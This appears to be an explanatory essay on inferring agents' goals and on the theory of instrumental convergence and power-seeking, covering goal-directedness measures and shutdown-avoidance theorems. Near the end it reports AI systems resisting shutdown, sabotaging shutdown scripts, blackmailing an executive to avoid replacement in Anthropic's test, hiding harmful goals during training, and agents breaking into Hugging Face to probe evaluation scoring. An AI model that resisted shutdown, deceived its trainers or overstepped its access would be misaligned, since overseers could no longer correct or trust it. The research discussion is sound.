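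The non-optimal agents in the main test planned the way the method assumes, which makes their goals easier to infer. When five people controlled the agent instead, the method still identified 79% of goals in the gem maze and 73% in the block problem. Its accuracy in the block problem fell from 87% to 43% when the agents used a much cruder estimate of the remaining distance than the method assumed. Goals are easier to infer from good planning, even if the observer's model of the planner is slightly wrong. In the gem maze, accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the agents used a better estimate than the method assumed.

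The researchers report accuracy only for goals, so it's unclear how well the method recovers the search budgets. Predicting an agent's next mistake would require knowing its search budget as well as its goal.

### A measure of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much a given goal helps to predict an agent's behaviour, rather than which goal the agent has. They follow Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it is useful for prediction.

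Their measure doesn't assume that the agent plans perfectly. For a single decision, it predicts each action a with probability

P(a) proportional to exp(β × EU(a))

where EU(a) is the action's expected utility under the goal and β sets the agent's competence. A β of 0 means random choice, and a very large β means the best action every time. The measure uses whichever β predicts the agent best, then compares the prediction with random guessing among N actions:

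score = average of [log P(a) − log(1/N)]

For a series of decisions, it adds up the scores.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the highest possible value for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

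The measure avoids the triviality problem by letting the observer specify what the goal may be about. If the goal may depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic agent gets the highest possible score for some goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be uninformative. Goals about the world outside the agent don't have this problem, and an agent always scores 0 for goals about things it can't affect.

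The ambiguity between goal and planner still remains. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for wanting cheese, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. The agent that takes the route through A would also score 0.69 both for wanting to visit A and for wanting a low cost, since it reliably picks the more expensive of two routes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest one could give a negative score to agents that do worse than chance. The agent would then score −0.69 for low cost, which would be a mistake if it wants a low cost but plans badly.

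They tested the measure in a small grid world where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards a cliff along one edge. A perfect agent scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 to 21.4 when the goal covered two to four squares. Success is weaker evidence of a goal when more ways of behaving would succeed, as with Simon's motor on an easy task.

Imperfect agents scored surprisingly low. An agent that usually took the best action but moved at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for its true goal, while the best-fitting goal found by a neural network scored 26.1. This is probably because the measure assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas this agent's random moves were as likely to be towards the cliff as in any other direction. An agent can therefore score low for a goal it pursues most of the time if its mistakes don't fit the pattern the measure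 assumes.

A high score on the measure also can't show whether a goal is instrumental or final. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a target only through some intermediate state, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the target. This helps an observer who can't wait to see distant results, because an agent that steers towards something next week must also be steering towards something tomorrow.

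### Whether goals are there to find

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. Some of its objections concern special cases, such as a world with no cheese for the mouse to find. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for it looks the same as one wandering at random. MacDermott and colleagues can accept this because they describe their score as the evidence that behaviour provides, and in a world without cheese it provides none.

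It is harder to decide how precisely to describe a goal. A tennis player who wins may want to win, to win by a wide margin or to win quickly. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food. In the grid world, when the goal covered several squares, the perfect agent went to the nearest ones, so a narrower goal of reaching just those squares fitted its behaviour better than its real goal. An observer could tell the two goals apart by moving the agent to the other side of the grid, but would have to think of that test.

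Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that heads away from the cheese may be bluffing. The single-agent measure doesn't cover this case, and methods from game theory quickly come to require too much computation as the number of possible decisions grows.

They doubt that looking inside a system will settle what its goal is. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that a goal can be hard to read from raw weights, but it's weak evidence about probes in general. The successful probes of the Sokoban network read its activity while it was playing, and those researchers confirmed their findings by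 changing that activity.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures describe the fit between a model and a system, not a property of the system alone. They recommend observing agents in realistic simulations instead. A good fit may be enough for someone who only wants to predict behaviour, if it holds in the situations that matter. Simulations have a similar limitation, since they may differ from the setting where people later use the agent.

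### What past behaviour can't settle

Even when we know an agent's goal, we still have to infer its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* assumes that a model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derives bounds on what the agent could do in situations where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone, so a better method of analysing the same observations can't narrow them.

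The small map shows how such a limit arises. Suppose we know that an agent wants the lowest cost and plans perfectly, and it always travels through B at a cost of 4. It must believe that the road from A to G costs at least 3, since otherwise it would go through A. It would behave the same way whether it believed the road costs 4 or 50.

If the road from B to G becomes cheaper and the agent learns of this, we can be sure it will keep using that road, but if a toll of 2 raises the cost of the route through B to 6, we can't predict what it will do. An agent that believes the other road costs 4 will switch to the route through A, which it expects to cost 5, while one that believes the other road costs 50 will keep going through B. We can't work out which agent we have from earlier trips through B at the old price, however many we observe.

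## Power-seeking: do predictions made for ideal agents hold for heuristic ones

An observer who can't work out an agent's goal may still be able to predict some of its behaviour, because some actions help with almost any goal. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that calculates digits of pi could both use more computers, and neither can work after someone switches it off.

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Many later writers treat these as forms of power. *Instrumental Convergence*, an If Anyone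 Builds It web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, compares such goals to refuelling, which nearly all drivers need to do wherever they are going.

Bostrom reasons that because these things would help with many goals, many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predictions of catastrophe depend on an even stronger claim, that AIs will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

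An exhaustive maximiser takes such costs into account because it compares whole plans. It seeks power only if the best plan for its goal involves doing so. Several mathematical results concern how many goals have that property.

### A theorem about optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied agents that follow an optimal policy in a finite world they can fully observe. Each state of the world has a reward. They define the power of a state s as

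power(s) = ((1 − g) / g) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from s onwards, and g is the discount factor. The average covers a range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

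Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is that state's average reward, 0.5. An agent that can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there gets the higher of two rewards, which averages about 0.67.

The theorem concerns what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is judged by counting across every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. If relabelling some states turns the options after action B into options available after action A, then, under some further conditions, at least as many of the shuffled versions make A optimal as make B optimal. This holds for any starting reward function, even one that rewards only shutdown.

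Another version covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. Given any one state where such an agent could stay forever, most reward functions lead it to end up elsewhere. Researchers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost that would immediately end the game, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score. The theorem also applies to states other than shutdown, so a robot of this kind tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room.

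Optimal agents don't always choose the action that gives them more power. Turner and colleagues give an example where one action leaves three final states reachable and another leaves only two of those three. The first action leads to more power (0.75 versus 0.67), but it takes longer to reach the two states that both actions leave open, so the second action is optimal with probability two-thirds.

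Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also note that trained agents are rarely optimal, which leaves open whether the tendency to seek power depends on optimality.

### Agents that don't optimise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the tendency to seek power depends on whether changing an agent's goal redirects its choice, not on whether the agent plans optimally. They call a decision procedure retargetable if, for every goal that leads it to one set of outcomes, shuffling the values that goal assigns to outcomes can lead it to another set instead.

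Suppose a machine can end up in three ways. It can switch off, or it can stay on and do task A or task B. One outcome has a utility of 10, another 5 and the third 0, which gives six possible rankings. The table shows the chance that four kinds of agent stay on:

| Where "off" ranks | Rankings | Exhaustive maximiser | Better of two random draws | Random choice among outcomes worth at least 3 | Fixed habit of switching off |
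|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| last | 2 | 100% | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| second | 2 | 100% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| first | 2 | 0% | 44% | 50% | 0% |

The exhaustive maximiser stays on in four of the six rankings. The second agent draws two outcomes at random, possibly the same one twice, and takes the better, which is best-of-n selection with n = 2. It switches off for five of the nine equally likely pairs when "off" ranks first, three when that outcome ranks second and one when it ranks last. The second agent is therefore more likely to stay on than to switch off in the same four rankings where the maximiser stays on.

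The third agent accepts anything good enough. It is more likely to stay on than switch off under two of the six rankings and equally likely to do either under the other four, so its tendency to stay on is weaker. The agent with a fixed habit switches off whatever its goal is, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Averaged over the six rankings, each of the first three agents stays on two-thirds of the time. So would an agent that picked an outcome at random, or one that always sought the worst outcome. This tendency arises because there are two ways to stay on and one way to switch off, and it requires no skill at planning. With 99 tasks instead of two, all of these averages would rise to 99%.

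Skill also matters because an agent can only choose outcomes it knows how to reach. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character explores a temple. The learning program DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change to its rewards can make it leave. Suppose a better program can also explore the next three rooms. If a key in the first room is worth more than a sword in another, the program may stay, but swapping the two values makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will make agents easier to redirect, and so more inclined to seek power.

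It also matters whether an agent scores its actions or their results. Suppose the character has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. An agent that gives each move a random score and takes the highest will climb down a fifth of the time. An agent that instead randomly scores each scene it could see 1,000 steps later tends to survive, because far more scenes are possible if it lives.

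A planner with a short look-ahead can miss the value of staying on. Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips an hour and could run until closing time, five hours away, but its owner will switch it off after two hours. Disabling the switch takes an hour. An exhaustive maximiser disables it and makes 40 paperclips instead of 20. A machine that looks one hour ahead never disables it, because an hour spent on the switch yields no paperclips and an hour of work yields ten. A machine that looks three hours ahead disables it by the second hour at the latest, because at that point disabling it yields 20 paperclips over the next three hours, compared with 10 if the switch is left alone.

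A short look-ahead isn't a reliable safeguard, though. If training had given the machine an evaluation function that rated a working off switch as very bad, it might disable the switch after looking only one hour ahead.

### What the counts leave out

Staying on is valuable in the table because the agent can choose between the tasks afterwards. If chance picked the task instead, an exhaustive maximiser would compare the utility of switching off with the average utility of the two tasks. It would stay on when "off" is worth 0, switch off when it is worth 10, and have no preference when it is worth 5. The tendency to stay on disappears, even though staying on still leads to two of the three possible outcomes. The same holds for an agent that expects its own later choices to be no better than chance.

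Gallow proves a general version. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random, with no bias toward any outcome. In any single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or can choose again later. Under an extra assumption about how her desires are distributed, she favours acts that leave less to chance. She also tends to keep her desires, and favours acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one per day, and taking one ends the game. Each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so she is 90% likely to wait on the first day.

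An option that leads to more choices can also carry a greater risk of death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow also notes that a world without people might give Sia fewer choices, since other agents create many of the decisions she faces.

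Sia is biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose that with new desires she would certainly choose a, while with her present ones she could choose a or b. Changing is best only if "change and get a" is the best of the three possible outcomes, so she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, on the grounds that once an agent has dropped a goal, not pursuing it is no longer a failure to pursue its own goals.

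In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the original prediction. He argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. If one door leads to outcomes a and b and another to c and d, which door is better depends on the goal. A third door that leads to all four outcomes is at least as good as either of the others for any goal, unless opening it has a drawback. Tarsney therefore expects the prediction to be more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

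Thorstad objects that the count depends on how one divides the outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep. By the theorem's logic, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. In the table's example, splitting "off" into three such states would make one of them the best outcome in 60% of rankings.

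If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers could solve the problem by building a Dreamland. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally. But if so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. The observer would have to count only the differences the agent cares about, which requires knowing something about its goal.

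### Goals that training could produce

The theorems also count every goal made by shuffling the values of outcomes equally, however unlikely that goal is. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but his upbringing made that very unlikely. If he could also blackmail or murder her, 18 of the 24 possible shuffles would rank a crime first, yet the added options would barely change his chance of committing one. He argues that an AI trained to value people's welfare likewise lacks the harmful goals among the shuffles because of its training, not just by luck.

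Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but thought avoiding power-seeking might still be hard. Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained agent's goal may differ from the reward function it was trained on, so counting reward functions doesn't directly count the goals of trained agents.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only goals that fit an agent's training. Suppose training never included shutdown or a certain room. One goal that fits the training gives a single reward of 5 for shutdown and nothing for the room. Swapping the two rewards produces another goal that fits equally well, but the agent can now collect 5 at every step it spends in the room. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds up to 50, so the agent avoids shutdown. Even a reward of 1 per step in the room would add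 up to 10, more than the single 5 for shutdown.

This answers part of Thorstad's objection, because it shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with goals that favour avoiding shutdown. It doesn't show how likely training is to produce those goals. The room's advantage also depends on shutdown giving reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, the shutdown state gives reward at every step, which would remove that advantage.

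*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could favour harmful long-term goals. An AI with such a goal would behave well during training if it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else. It would then earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the goal behind its good behaviour. The argument assumes that the AI already has the goal and plans well enough to hide it, so it is stronger for capable planners than for agents that follow simple habits.

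Thorstad replies that known cases of AIs learning the wrong goal mostly involve simple systems, such as the agents that collected useless keys. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that designers may not need to spell out every exception, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act. For example, the language models that walked into walls in mazes could correctly say that the walls were there.

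Even an AI that wants power might want other things more. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to countries, which seek power but don't usually try to destroy every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in rival countries.

### Consequences or shaped dispositions

Much of the current dispute is about how advanced AIs will make decisions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that predictions of AI takeover often assume a model that pursues one narrow goal purely by reasoning about consequences. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically much more complex. He still considers power-seeking a real risk, but doesn't think general arguments about incentives show that it is inevitable.

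One way to defend this position is to compare two programming agents. The first searches for the actions most likely to get the software written, and may find that taking control of more computers would help. The second has been trained to respond to requests for software by writing code. It could understand the argument for taking control and still not act on it, just as a person can accept that a plan would work without wanting to carry it out. Human experts often act like the second agent within their field, immediately recognising a good choice that a novice would have to work out.

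The other side emphasises what strong planning makes possible. The page for *If Anyone Builds It*, which represents the 2025 case for alarm, argues that a superintelligence with strange goals would be dangerous even if it had no wish to hurt people, because it would be indifferent to them. Critics of Amodei argue that an AI that never seeks power or resources may be too weak for the most ambitious uses. They also argue that if one company builds a capable AI without these tendencies, another could build a stronger one that has them. This last point is a prediction about developers, so it could be true even if a particular AI never seeks power.

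Arbital gives a reason to expect developers to want AIs that reason about consequences across many subjects, as a person does when planning to win a chess tournament, use the prize money to rent a car and drive to a shop for milk. An AI without this ability would be safer but much less useful. An AI that imitates people wouldn't avoid this kind of reasoning, because to imitate a planner accurately it has to represent the planning somehow.

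Shaped dispositions can also lead to power-seeking. As Arbital points out, convergent strategies can arise without explicit forecasts if some process selects behaviour for its results. If training rewards an agent for finishing long tasks, the agent may learn to work around anything that interrupts them, including an off switch. As with the agents that collected useless keys, an observer could predict this habit better from what training rewarded than from the agent's goal.

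A disposition can also protect people. A model could be flexible about every task and still stop whenever its operator told it to. It would switch off like the agent in the table that always does, but only when asked. An exhaustive maximiser would behave this way only if obeying the request counted towards its goal. A model might instead stop out of trained habit, without weighing the consequences, though the habit could fail in situations unlike its training.

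The two accounts differ when an unfamiliar action would bring power. An agent that reasons well about consequences should find the action and take it if it serves the goal, while an agent acting from dispositions shaped by training should usually ignore it unless it resembles something training rewarded. The evidence so far suggests that systems can combine planning with such dispositions. The Sokoban network learned to plan, but only for Sokoban, and language models' failures often vary from run to run, which a single fixed aim would not produce.

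### Instrumental behaviour in language models

Researchers can test whether a model is planning or acting from habit by varying whether a resource is useful, as they did with the key in GPT-OSS-20B's mazes. They could make the same comparison with money, computing power or access to accounts.

Shutdown tests are harder to interpret. Clearer instructions largely stopped models from sabotaging a shutdown script, as one would expect if they resisted shutdown only to finish the task. The instructions should have made less difference if survival had been a goal in itself. But a model trained to finish tasks might behave the same way without forecasting anything, so the result doesn't show how the models reached their decision.

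Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested a more extreme case by giving 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Blackmail almost never occurred when the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict with its assigned goal.

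The comparison shows that the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals caused the blackmail, as instrumental convergence would predict. But models also used blackmail when they faced replacement without any conflict over goals, even though an agent that cared only about its assigned goal would have had much less reason to resist. They may have valued their own survival, or they may have continued the kind of story the emails suggested. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other ways of preventing the replacement, so the high rate is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary work.

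METR's August 2026 investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, concluded that the OpenAI agents involved seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. This suggests that they sought access for a narrow purpose rather than power in general.
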